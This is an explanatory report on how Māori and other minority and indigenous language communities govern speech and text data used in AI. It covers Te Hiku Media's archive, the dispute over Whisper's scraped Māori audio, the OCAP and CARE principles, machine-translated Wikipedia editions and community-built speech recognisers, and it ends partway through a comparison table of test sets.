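# Community governance of minority and indigenous language data in AI models

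## What does it mean for a community to govern a language model's data?

Community governance of language data means that the speakers of a language, usually through their own institution, decide who may record it, who may train AI models on the recordings and texts, and who may use those models. Two collections of spoken Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand, illustrate this because they were created in opposite ways.

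Te Hiku Media, a radio station that belongs to five tribes of New Zealand's far north, has broadcast in Māori for over thirty years. Its archive holds interviews with elders, community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses. In its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station describes itself as the guardian of this material, not its owner. It does not release the data openly, and it handles each request for the data, or for tools built from it, according to Māori custom.

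OpenAI trained its speech model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio found online with transcripts (Radford, Kim et al., 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). About 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (Context, 2023), and OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment. Papa Reo, Te Hiku Media's language technology project, asked in a post where the indigenous data had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to build on it and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*).

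The station's archive is governed data, meaning that a community or its institution set the terms for collecting and releasing it. The audio used to train Whisper is scraped data, which a company copied from the web without asking the people who made it. Governing an archive does not by itself keep a language out of other people's models. ChatGPT answers questions in fluent standard Māori, even though only 4.3% of New Zealanders speak the language fluently, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026).

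### How a model comes to speak a language

A language model gets most of its knowledge of a language in pretraining, when it learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most companies publish little about what that text contains. The Swiss public project Apertus is an exception. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that its training data contains 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. That share is unusually high. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists an English-centred open model for which all languages other than English together make up about 5% of the data.

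*Pearl-Chat* (2026), a project that built a model of the Ugandan language Luganda from scratch, gives some idea of how much pretraining matters. In a version trained without it, correct grammatical agreement fell from 98.5% to 48.2%. This is stronger evidence that pretraining helps than of how much it helps. The full model had a perplexity of 1.20 on the validation text, roughly as if it were choosing between 1.2 equally likely tokens at each point, which suggests that the validation text closely resembled the training text.

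When a language has little text, a model relies on cross-lingual transfer, which means using what it learned in one language to work in another. *Climbing the Ladder* (2026) describes a Sicilian translator built this way. Its developers first trained it on Italian and English, for which the web has plenty of parallel text. They then used a machine-made Sicilian version of the same material, followed by Sicilian text that they had paired with machine translations. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on text from Arba Sicula, a bilingual Sicilian-English journal. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

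Fine-tuning a chatbot means training the model on many examples of instructions paired with good answers. Many small languages drop out at this stage. Apertus covered 1,811 languages in pretraining but only 149, about one in twelve, in all later stages. In the English-centred model, 3.01% of the fine-tuning data was multilingual.

Developers then train the model on judgements about its answers. Much of its helpfulness and its tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. In the usual method, described in the survey *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), people rank answers or choose between them, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the second model's scores guide further training. Recent pipelines add more stages. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and then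 with preference training. They then train the smaller of their two models in a further stage based on a published charter of values.

Data for these last stages is probably the scarcest in a small language, because somebody who speaks it has to compare the answers. There are exceptions, such as the African preference data in the first Apertus release. But the typical small language has a little text in pretraining, almost none in fine-tuning and little or nothing after that. The model may then write the language tolerably but have learned what to say and what to refuse mostly from English. This is one suspected cause of the safety gap, the difference between how often a model behaves harmfully in one language and in English.

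Transfer from other languages is the best substitute for a language's own data when the languages are similar. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that training on a varied set of languages helped well-resourced languages of a similar type about as much as including them directly, while low-resource languages of a distant type gained more from examples of their own.

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) tested whether training four speech models on forty low-resource languages helped them with ten others. Before any training on the ten new languages, the small version of Whisper scored 11.0 points higher than it did without the forty languages, but a larger version gained only 1.9 points and one model gained nothing. After training on 25 short clips from each new language, the models that had also trained on the forty languages did slightly worse in seven of eight comparisons,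 by up to 1.7 points. With 100 or 1,000 clips, the differences were small and in both directions.

The experiment shows that a few recordings in the language itself can help a model more than a great many in other small languages, which gives whoever holds such recordings some leverage. It does not show that transfer is useless, because all four models had already been pretrained at large scale.

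### Low-resource, minority, indigenous

"Low-resource" and "minority" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A low-resource language has little digital text or recorded speech to train on, however many people speak it. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) treats Swahili as low-resource, though tens of millions of people in East Africa use it. A minority language is spoken by a minority of a state's people. German is a minority language in Italy, but there is plenty of German data for training models.

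*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes Indigenous Peoples as having continuity with their pre-colonial societies and seeking to pass on their cultures, knowledge and ties to their territories through their own institutions. It adds that these peoples keep the right to determine who belongs. The United Nations estimated in 2009 that they numbered more than 370 million people in over 90 countries.

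Minority, indigenous and low-resource languages are overlapping but distinct categories. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) groups Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw together as low-resource, which is reasonable given how little data they have, but their political situations have little in common. Aranese is a form of Occitan with a few thousand speakers in a Spanish valley. Guarani is an indigenous language that most Paraguayans speak, including many who are not indigenous. Jinghpaw is the language of a minority in Myanmar. Māori and the Sámi languages of northern Europe belong to all three categories.

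The distinction matters for governance because the strongest claims to control data rest on the rights of indigenous peoples, while the technical problem is a lack of data. Swahili, for example, has too little data, but its speakers have no obvious claim based on indigenous rights. Most indigenous languages also lack data. Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues (2024) write in *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* that very few have enough text to build tools with machine learning.

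### Speech, and how to count its errors

Many small languages are mainly spoken, so community projects often start with speech technology. Speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and speech synthesis turns text into speech. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) announced a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori, the first of its kind.

The standard measure for recognition is the word error rate:

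WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system got wrong (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "the boat left the harbour before dawn" and the system writes "the goat left harbour before the dawn". One word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, so the rate is 3/7, or about 43%. Because added words count, a bad system can have a rate above 100%.

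Radford and colleagues note that word error rate penalises every difference from the reference transcript, including harmless differences of style. On several datasets, standardising the text before counting errors cut the rate by as much as half. In a language like Māori, which marks long vowels with a macron, a system that recognises every word correctly but omits the macrons will score poorly unless the tester ignores them. Whoever runs the test decides whether to count the missing macrons as errors, which is a judgement about the language.

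### Where a community can exercise control

A community can have a say at five points: the recording of the language, access to the data, the trained model, the test set, and deployment.

A community that controls recording decides who speaks, in which dialect and with what consent. Scrapers collect data without a community's trust, whereas Te Hiku Media credits its success in gathering data to the trust it built with Māori communities.

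Most people think of data governance as control over who can access the data, but that control is incomplete. According to Te Hiku Media, anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, which may include training a model. Some developers let website owners opt out. For example, Apertus's training data excludes pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers not to collect them, including older copies of those pages. But only the site's owner can opt out, so an elder whose interview is on someone else's site cannot.

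Groups that all speak of sovereignty make opposite choices about the trained model. Pearl-Chat's developers released their Luganda work under a permissive open licence, arguing that this keeps the language's resources accessible and editable. Te Hiku Media applies the same guardianship to its data and to the tools made from it. The choice has lasting effects because a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) cannot recall the copies.

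Control over test data gets less attention than it deserves. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes researchers asking communities for intensive labelling work without giving them any say over the resulting models. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) proposes that communities keep the test data in their own environment and that auditors bring the models there. A community could then evaluate models it had no part in building, including those trained on scraped data. Of the five forms of control, this one may depend least on what data has already leaked.

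Governing deployment means deciding who may use a working system and for what. Anyone who wants to connect to Papa Reo's language tools must first sign a legally binding agreement (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). This requirement works only for a model that stays on the community's own servers. Peter-Lucas Jones, the head of Te Hiku Media, made a broader claim when he told Context that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". Apple's Siri does not run on Te Hiku Media's servers, so his claim needs a basis other than possession of the model.

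### Data sovereignty, OCAP and CARE

The basis for community governance is data sovereignty, the claim that a people has the right to govern data about it, including recordings and texts in its language. Governments use the same term to mean that data falls under the law of the state where it is stored. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) contrasts this with the indigenous version, which holds that the laws of the people the data concerns should apply, wherever the server is.

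The right is also collective, and privacy law is poorly suited to collective rights. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Every speaker in an archive could consent individually without anyone asking the community as a whole.

An early worked-out version came from health research in Canada. In 1998 the committee behind a First Nations and Inuit health survey drew up principles that became known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. First Nations had long complained that outsiders studied them to excess and did not return the results. FNIGC's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre, explains the four terms:

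- Ownership: a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
- Control: First Nations may seek control over every stage of research and of managing information that affects them.
- Access: they must be able to get at data about themselves wherever it is held, and to decide who else may.
- Possession: they have physical control of the data, which is how they assert and protect ownership in practice.

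FNIGC insists that these principles are specific to First Nations, not common to all indigenous peoples. Māori advocates, for example, tend not to speak of ownership. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports the technologist Amber Craig's view that information is a living treasure for people to steward rather than own. The two positions may differ little in practice, since FNIGC also speaks of stewardship and Craig also wants the data to stay in Māori hands.

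Indigenous scholars and their allies drafted the international CARE principles at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, released them in 2019 and formally published them in 2020. Collective benefit means that indigenous peoples should gain from the data. Authority to control means that they set the rules for the data, even when others hold it. Responsibility means that those who work with the data must build respectful relationships and local skills, and ground the data in indigenous languages and cultures. Ethics means that indigenous peoples' own assessment of harm and benefit is decisive.

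Both sets of principles conflict with the ideal of open data, in which researchers share as much as they can with everyone. OCAP, which is older than much of the open-data movement, starts from the premise that the community owns the data. CARE responds directly to the movement, whose FAIR standard says that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that such standards encourage sharing "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts".

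Te Hiku Media makes the more practical objection that most indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open source technology. If anyone may train a model on an archive, those with the most computing power will get the most from it.

The station also acknowledges in its account that communities withholding knowledge for fear of exploitation may end up keeping it from their own people, which would stop the passing down of knowledge they wanted to protect. CARE does not require secrecy, and its drafters meant it to work alongside FAIR. Moshagen and colleagues, for example, rely heavily on CARE in an article about Sámi language tools that their university releases under open licences.

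The CARE principles cannot by themselves constrain a developer who ignores them. A community can exercise possession, the last of the OCAP principles, without an outsider's agreement, but possession protects only the data the community still holds. For many languages, a good deal of text and speech is already on the public web.

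## What do models learn from when no community has supplied the data?

Developers who have no agreement with a language's speakers can still find material in the language online, mainly captioned audio, small Wikipedia editions, machine-translated web pages and text generated by language models. They rarely know who made it and, for a small language, may have no colleague who can read it.

Models can still write a language well when no community has supplied the data. According to the IEEE Spectrum article *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), Claude and Perplexity write the Māori of schools and national television as fluently as ChatGPT does. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, acknowledges in the article that the overseas companies' models work well, but objects that the companies scraped the data without asking Māori for any input. But the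 Māori language has parliamentary debates, government documents and university theses online, and most small languages have nothing comparable.

### Scraped audio and the Whisper dispute

OpenAI used programs to sort the audio and transcripts in Whisper's training set, so the sorting did not require anyone who knew the languages. One program predicted the language of the speech and another predicted the language of the text. If the two predictions matched, OpenAI used the pair as an example of transcription. If they differed and the text was in English, OpenAI used the pair as an example of translation into English. It dropped all other pairs.

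That rule affects how to read the best-known number in the dispute. Radford and colleagues list all 1,381 Māori hours under translation and none under transcription. The figure therefore counts hours of audio that a program labelled as Māori and that came with English text, which doesn't establish that OpenAI had 1,381 hours of Māori speech.

Such labels can be very wrong, as they were for Welsh. It had 8,263 hours of translation data, the fourth-largest amount of any language and more than French or Spanish, but only 73 hours of transcription data. Radford and colleagues looked into this and found that most of the "Welsh" translation data was English speech with English captions. They describe no such check for Māori. Their list also includes 1,614 hours for Latin, more than for Swedish or Greek, so Welsh was probably not the only language with mislabelled data.

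Although OpenAI listed no Māori transcription data for Whisper, the largest model transcribed Māori with a word error rate of 38.5% on FLEURS, a multilingual test set that itself contains errors. Its error rates were 89% for Hausa, 95% for Yoruba and 121% for Shona, all of which also had no transcription hours listed. Māori has few sounds and a regular spelling, which would make a model's guesses more accurate. But the model was probably also trained on some written Māori, perhaps in recordings filed under another language or in English captions that contained Māori words. The figure of 1,381 hours could both overstate how much Māori OpenAI used and miss some of it.

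Papa Reo's questions, which Willison quoted, were as much about permission to use the data as about where it came from. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that the people releasing Whisper work with Māori on how their data could be used, then retrain the model without the language. Another user, sanchit-gandhi, replied that the Māori audio was scraped from the web like everything else, and that only OpenAI had the dataset and could retrain the model.

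The same user suggested a workaround. Before transcribing, Whisper picks a marker for the language it detects. An operator can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero so that the model never selects Māori. This affects only the copies whose operators make the change, and it doesn't remove anything the model learned. Keoni Mahelona, who wrote the Papa Reo post with three colleagues, replied that they wanted to know which recordings had gone into the model and how OpenAI had obtained them, and were not seeking the data itself.

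OpenAI has not said in any detail where Whisper's training audio came from. According to the public record, the audio came from the web, had transcripts and passed through automatic filters. The record does not list the websites, so Te Hiku Media cannot tell from it whether its broadcasts are in the training set. YouTube is an obvious candidate. In a lawsuit described in Maginative's *YouTube Creator Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Unauthorized Use of Video Transcripts*, David Millette alleges that OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube content and trained on the text. But that allegation is about the use of transcripts and does not establish the source of Whisper's audio.

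Whisper is not unusual in this. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, said that some large datasets hold "Indigenous data with unexplained origins" (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). Because it is unclear how many of the 1,381 hours are really Māori, any estimate of how much Whisper gained from Māori speakers is unreliable. The objection about permission would stand even if only a tenth of the hours were Māori.

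Mislabelling also seems to make the models worse. For transcription, Radford and colleagues found that the amount of training data in a language predicted the error rate well, with a squared correlation of 0.83 between the logarithms of the two. The error rate halved with every sixteenfold increase in data. For translation, the squared correlation between hours of data and quality was only 0.24, and they suspect that this is partly because some languages were wrongly identified. Despite the many hours of data labelled as Welsh, the language scored only 13 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations.

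Captions bring another kind of error, because older speech recognition programs produced many of them. A model trained on these captions learns the older programs' mistakes and habits. OpenAI wrote rules to filter out machine captions, such as discarding transcripts that were entirely in capitals or had no commas. After training a first model, OpenAI's researchers inspected the data sources by hand, starting with those that were both large and error-prone, and found machine captions that the rules had missed. Sources in a small language tend to be small, so this order would leave most of them until last.

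### Small Wikipedia editions

Wikipedia is free to reuse and easy to download, so developers who need text in a small language often start there. It has editions in over 340 languages, and volunteers are developing and testing about 400 more. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had portions made this way.

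These two figures are not comparable. The African figure is the volunteers' own estimate of whole articles, while the Inuktitut figure leaves out the shortest pages and counts any page containing machine-made text. The share of machine-made text in the Inuktitut edition could therefore be well below two-thirds.

Some models depend heavily on Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia made up more than half of the training data for models translating some African languages with millions of speakers, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In 2022, a German research team found that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages.

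Together these facts suggest a feedback loop:

1. A translation program learns a language from a small amount of text and makes frequent mistakes in it.
2. Someone who does not speak the language uses the program to write encyclopedia articles, and nobody corrects them.
3. A crawler collects the articles and files them under that language, with nothing to distinguish them from a native speaker's writing.
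4. The next model trains on them and learns the mistakes as normal usage. People then use that model to write more articles.

If Wikipedia supplied half of a model's training text in some language, and half of that Wikipedia edition was uncorrected machine translation, a quarter of the model's training text in that language would be machine output. This is only an indication of scale, because the estimates above come from different years and perhaps different languages.

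Direct evidence supports the first three steps, but the last is mostly inference. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø who has warned about badly run editions for years, told MIT Technology Review that it was "hard to imagine" there would be no consequences. His prediction is reasonable, but measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the machine-translated articles and having native speakers compare the output. Even a rough check is difficult when companies keep their training data confidential.

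The damage may also vary between models. Kevin Scannell, who builds software for endangered languages, argues in the same article that a model has "no grammar books" and "no dictionaries", only the text. This fits a translation program trained on little besides one language's Wikipedia. It fits a large chatbot less well, because a chatbot transfers a good deal from related languages and its training data may include a grammar of the language written in English. Errors that would ruin a small translation model might therefore do little harm to a chatbot, though that too needs testing.

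### The Greenlandic edition

The Greenlandic Wikipedia is the clearest case of an edition that outsiders wrote. It started around 2003, and nearly twenty years later it had about 1,500 articles by hundreds of contributors. MIT Technology Review reported that Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study the language, then took over its management and began by deleting almost everything. Many pages were not proper Greenlandic, though people who could not read the language might not notice. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, non-speakers had used translation tools that produced grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities.

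On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), on Meta-Wiki, lists the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. Machine-translated text, first from experimental Greenlandic translators and more recently from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and one administrator had been policing it alone. The committee also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It decided that any remaining content should move to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

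Closing the edition stops it from producing new nonsense but doesn't affect the copies developers have already downloaded. Dated copies of Wikipedia circulate as ready-made datasets. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, for example, describes University of Waikato researchers working with a September 2023 copy of the Māori edition. A Greenlandic page that Wehr deleted may still be in a dataset someone made the year before.

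The case also counts against the idea that more text is always better for a small language. Greenland has its own government, and Greenlandic has official status and tens of thousands of speakers. Its Wikipedia still failed because almost none of those speakers wanted to write it, even though the volunteers who filled it presumably meant well.

### Machine-translated web pages

Wikipedia has editors who can delete a page, but elsewhere on the web, site owners can use a plug-in to add a translated version of every page and never check the result. These pages enter training sets through Common Crawl, a regularly updated public copy of a large part of the web. Developers use a language identification program to sort the crawled pages by language, and they filter out pages that look like junk.

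*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) audited 205 single-language collections from five public datasets by having people read samples. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were of acceptable quality. Many had wrong or ambiguous language labels. The problems were worst in languages with little data, where a small number of misfiled English pages can outnumber the genuine ones.

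One of those five datasets was the multilingual version of C4, a cleaned-up form of Common Crawl. The Waikato researchers later examined its Māori part and said it was poor quality and often not Māori at all. They do not give an error rate, so their assessment supports the earlier audit but does not show whether the data has improved.

Their own project shows why people use machine translation even when they know it is bad. They wanted a chatbot that would run on local hardware under Māori control, but found no high-quality set of prompts and answers in Māori for fine-tuning one. So they put about 30% of Alpaca, an English set, through Google Translate, although a native speaker had judged that such translations tend to be poor. They added machine-translated articles on Māori deities and tribes, pairs of neighbouring sentences from Māori theses, and translation examples, then fine-tuned Meta's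 Llama 2 on the mixture.

The tuned model answered in Māori, while the untuned version had answered in English, but some of its answers had no useful content. When the researchers asked which Māori tribe lived in Waikato, it replied that the Māori tribe in Waikato was the Māori tribe of Waikato. When they asked what school was good for, it began a sentence and then kept repeating the word "momo" (kind or type). The machine translation may have contributed, but so may the model's small size, the low-precision arithmetic the researchers used to fit it on a cheap graphics card, and the crude pairing of thesis sentences. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* does not separate these causes.

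The same project also had a simpler failure, unrelated to translated text. T5, which was pretrained only on English, wrote "tngata" for "tāngata" (people) because its tokenizer did not handle letters with macrons. The multilingual version, mT5, kept the macrons. Its pretraining data included the poor Māori text from C4, but also other languages that use macrons, so this is weak evidence that poor Māori data is better than none.

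### Does filtering help?

Filtering probably helps with crude faults that are easy to detect, such as a page of English filed as Māori, a list of product codes or a transcript in capitals. Kreutzer and colleagues found that even people who did not speak a language could spot many of the problems in its data. But such people had missed those in the Greenlandic articles. A filter relies on the same surface signs as a non-speaker, so it is likely to pass text that has plausible letters and word endings but makes no sense.

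Whisper is the best-documented example here, but it offers only partial support for filtering. OpenAI's rules and later inspection removed many bad transcripts, but the Welsh error survived because it came from the filter's own language detector, which sorted the recordings. Radford and colleagues cite earlier research in which mixing machine-generated and human data significantly harmed translation systems, which is a good reason to filter. However, they do not compare Whisper with and without filtering, so the benefit for any particular language is unknown.

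Strict filtering also does more harm in a small language. A developer can discard 90% of the English web and have plenty left, but the same threshold in Inuktitut might leave a few hundred pages. If the filter's criteria come from the standard written language, it will tend to reject dialect. A fluent reader who checks a modest sample would catch what the filter misses, but scraping was supposed to make fluent readers unnecessary.

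### Text that models write

Newer machine-generated text is harder to detect because it reads well. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes OKA, an organisation that pays translators monthly stipends and uses language models for most of the work. One draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a page of a book on the family's origin. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, found that the page did not mention the family. This case does not involve a small language, where fewer people would be available to check.

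Developers also add model-written text to training sets on purpose, and it can be useful there. The Sicilian translator's developers, for example, knew which of their training text was machine-made. Problems start when such text is no longer labelled as machine-made and models train on each other's output round after round.

When models train on text generated by other models, rare words are the most likely to disappear. Suppose a dialect word appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model trained on the dialect produces it at the same rate. If someone generates 1,000 sentences to train the next model, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a new model trained only on those sentences will never produce the word, and neither will later models trained only on its output. Researchers call the general effect model collapse. Real training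 sets still contain human text, which slows or prevents the process, but languages with few human sentences online have less of this protection.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) applies this to dialects and offers twelve guidelines for using language models to build dictionaries, text collections and other resources. The paradox is that a model can speed up this work while pulling the dialect towards the standard language, which dominates its training data. For instance, a model asked to draft example sentences in a regional Arabic dialect may include Modern Standard Arabic forms. Each substitution is small and may go unnoticed until many have accumulated.

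The central rule is that text by human speakers stays the main material. Model-written text goes in a separate, labelled section with a record of the model, the date and the prompt. Zaghouani suggests that large projects might cap model-written text at 20%. A model should look up real examples before drafting, and if it finds too few, a human expert should take over. Native speakers review everything before release, and their disagreements are recorded because they may reflect real variation.

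If a project standardises the Gulf Arabic spelling *chinna* to *kinna*, it should keep the original and note that the change erases a difference in pronunciation. Otherwise a later model will have only *kinna* to learn from.

The guidelines also propose measuring drift between releases. The builder lists words and forms typical of the dialect and compares how often each appears, for example with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

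JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the proportions of each form in the old and new releases, M is their average, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much one set of proportions differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. If the dialect word for something falls from 30% to 10% of uses while the standard word rises from 70% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.05, which looks small even though the dialect word has lost two-thirds of its share. The result would be the same if the dialect word had risen from 10% to 30%. Someone who knows the dialect therefore has to decide what size of change matters and check its direction.

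Zaghouani presents the guidelines as conceptual and reports no experiments, so no measured threshold supports the suggested 20% cap. The guidelines also depend on fluent speakers with time to review, which small languages lack most. The Greenlandic Wikipedia, for example, had one active administrator. The labels affect only those who choose to read them, so a scraper that copies a separated dataset can merge the human and machine-made parts again in a single step.

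## How do communities build their own speech models, and how well do they work?

A community building a speech recogniser without scraped data needs recordings, accurate transcripts and a test that reflects how its members speak. Te Hiku Media had to produce all three, and its staff have published an unusually detailed account of how they did it.

### From the radio archive to a first model

Te Hiku Media has kept recordings of its broadcasts since 1990. One programme, Te Hāora o te Reo Māori (the Māori language hour), aired interviews with elders who were native speakers. The topics interested listeners, but the main purpose was to share the elders' language, according to Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* traces the technical work to 2013, when elders met at Mahimaru Marae, a traditional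 meeting place. They resolved to nurture the Māori spoken in their region and to use new technology so that it would survive. By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews.

The staff wanted a recogniser to make this archive easier to use, but they could not train one on untranscribed recordings because a recogniser learns from audio paired with text. An hour of audio can take a person up to 40 hours to transcribe, according to SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026). At that rate, a thousand hours of tape would take 20 people a year.

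In 2018 Te Hiku Media avoided the problem by starting from the text and asking people to read it aloud. Lee's article for the chipmaker NVIDIA, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, reports that more than 2,500 people recorded over 200,000 phrases in ten days, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. That is about seven minutes per person. Duncan and colleagues put the first model's training data at nearly 400 hours, so people probably kept contributing after the ten days.

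The first model transcribed only Māori. It used DeepSpeech, a design from the software organisation Mozilla that is based on recurrent neural networks. These networks process sound in order and carry forward information from earlier in the recording.

Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation because readers speak clearly, do not interrupt each other and say only what is on the page. A model trained mainly on such recordings would probably struggle with the elders' interviews, which were much of the reason for building it.

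### Transcribing the archive

For the later models, Te Hiku Media's language experts transcribed recordings from the archive. They began without consistent spelling, then wrote guidelines on spelling, how to write numbers, what counts as a verbatim transcript, which reference works to consult for unfamiliar words, and where one utterance ends and the next begins.

Dividing speech into utterances takes some judgement. The elders speak slowly and pause mid-thought, which software can mistake for the end of a sentence. Younger speakers run their sentences together. The transcribers kept each thought as one utterance, even when the speaker stopped for breath. Many other utterances are only a word or two, such as "āe" (yes), often said while someone else is talking.

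One person transcribes each recording and a senior language expert reviews the transcript. When the audio is hard to make out, the two discuss the possibilities and agree on an answer, using what they know about the language and the subject. Small inconsistencies in the transcripts can affect the model. It had trouble with long numbers, and Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, suspect this was partly because some transcripts had spaces after the commas, as in "1, 000, 000".

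The same experts decide what may go into the training data. They can remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that only certain people should have. Te Hiku Media therefore largely combines checking quality and governing access into one job, done by people who understand the recordings.

### A small bilingual model

Māori speakers often switch between Māori and English, sometimes within a sentence, so Te Hiku Media replaced its Māori-only model with one that transcribes both languages. It trained the new model from scratch on its own data, because little labelled Māori speech was available elsewhere and its principles required permission for any data it used. Fine-tuning Whisper would have meant using a model trained on audio of unknown origin.

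The new model is a type of Conformer, a design that combines two ways of finding patterns in sound. Convolution detects patterns over short stretches, such as the change from a consonant to a vowel, while attention relates sounds that are further apart. A decoder then builds the transcript from a set of 1,024 word pieces, predicting each one from the sound and the pieces before it. It tracks several candidate transcripts and returns the most probable.

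Te Hiku Media's model has 120 million parameters, or weights. The largest Whisper models have 1.55 billion, about 13 times as many, and MMS, Meta's speech model for more than a thousand languages, has 1 billion. At two bytes per parameter, Te Hiku Media's model would take up about 240 megabytes and the largest Whisper about 3.1 gigabytes. Small models suit an organisation that wants to run everything itself. Keoni Mahelona told a reporter supported by the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku Media's computer was "just sitting on a rack in Kaitaia", a poor rural town.

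The word error rate on Te Hiku Media's own test set fell from 27% with the first model to 10% with a later one. The training data also grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the model's design changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to either alone. More data could explain much of it. Radford and colleagues found that, across Whisper's languages, the error rate halved with every sixteenfold increase in training data. If the same pattern held within Māori, 12.5 times as much data would reduce the error rate from 27% to about 14%. This is only a rough guide, since differences between languages may not predict what happens within one.

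Te Hiku Media says its speech recognition model is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for bilingual speech, according to IEEE Spectrum. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the model makes more than twice as many errors per word when speakers mix languages.

### A better score that the language experts rejected

One version of the model often omitted text when a second person began to speak, then resumed when the first speaker returned. To fix this, according to Leoni and colleagues, the language specialists built a 60-minute test from radio news segments, each with a presenter and two interview clips, and the engineers made extra training examples by joining recordings of different speakers. The next model handled changes of speaker better and had a lower word error rate.

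The new version also misspelled some words that earlier versions had spelled correctly. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. The new version sometimes wrote such words with an "h" and split them in two. For example, it wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which puts a word for dancing next to a word for the front and makes no sense.

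The model had also started to confuse "ko" and "kua", two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists were willing to release it with that fault, because either word gave a grammatical sentence, but they would not release a model that had stopped recognising the local pronunciation. Te Hiku Media answers to the five tribes of the far north, and a lower error rate did not make up for failing to represent how they speak.

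The team suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English speech it had recently added to the training data. In English, an "h" sound usually corresponds to a written "h", which could have weakened the link between that sound and the Māori "wh". The team added about 90 hours of Māori recordings with much regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. It resolved the fault well enough for release, and the error rate improved again.

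The team added both sets of data at the same time, so the result does not show which one helped or whether English had caused the fault. It still shows the value of having people who know the dialect read the transcripts before release, because a developer looking only at the average, which had improved, would have released the worse model.

### Te Taumata and the elders' speech

Te Hiku Media's test set, Te Taumata, contains about ten and a half hours of speech by 37 people. Its staff built it because they did not trust the Māori part of FLEURS, on which OpenAI had tested Whisper. Duncan and colleagues compare the two:

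| | Te Taumata | FLEURS, Māori part |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

Te Taumata reports results separately for several kinds of speech:

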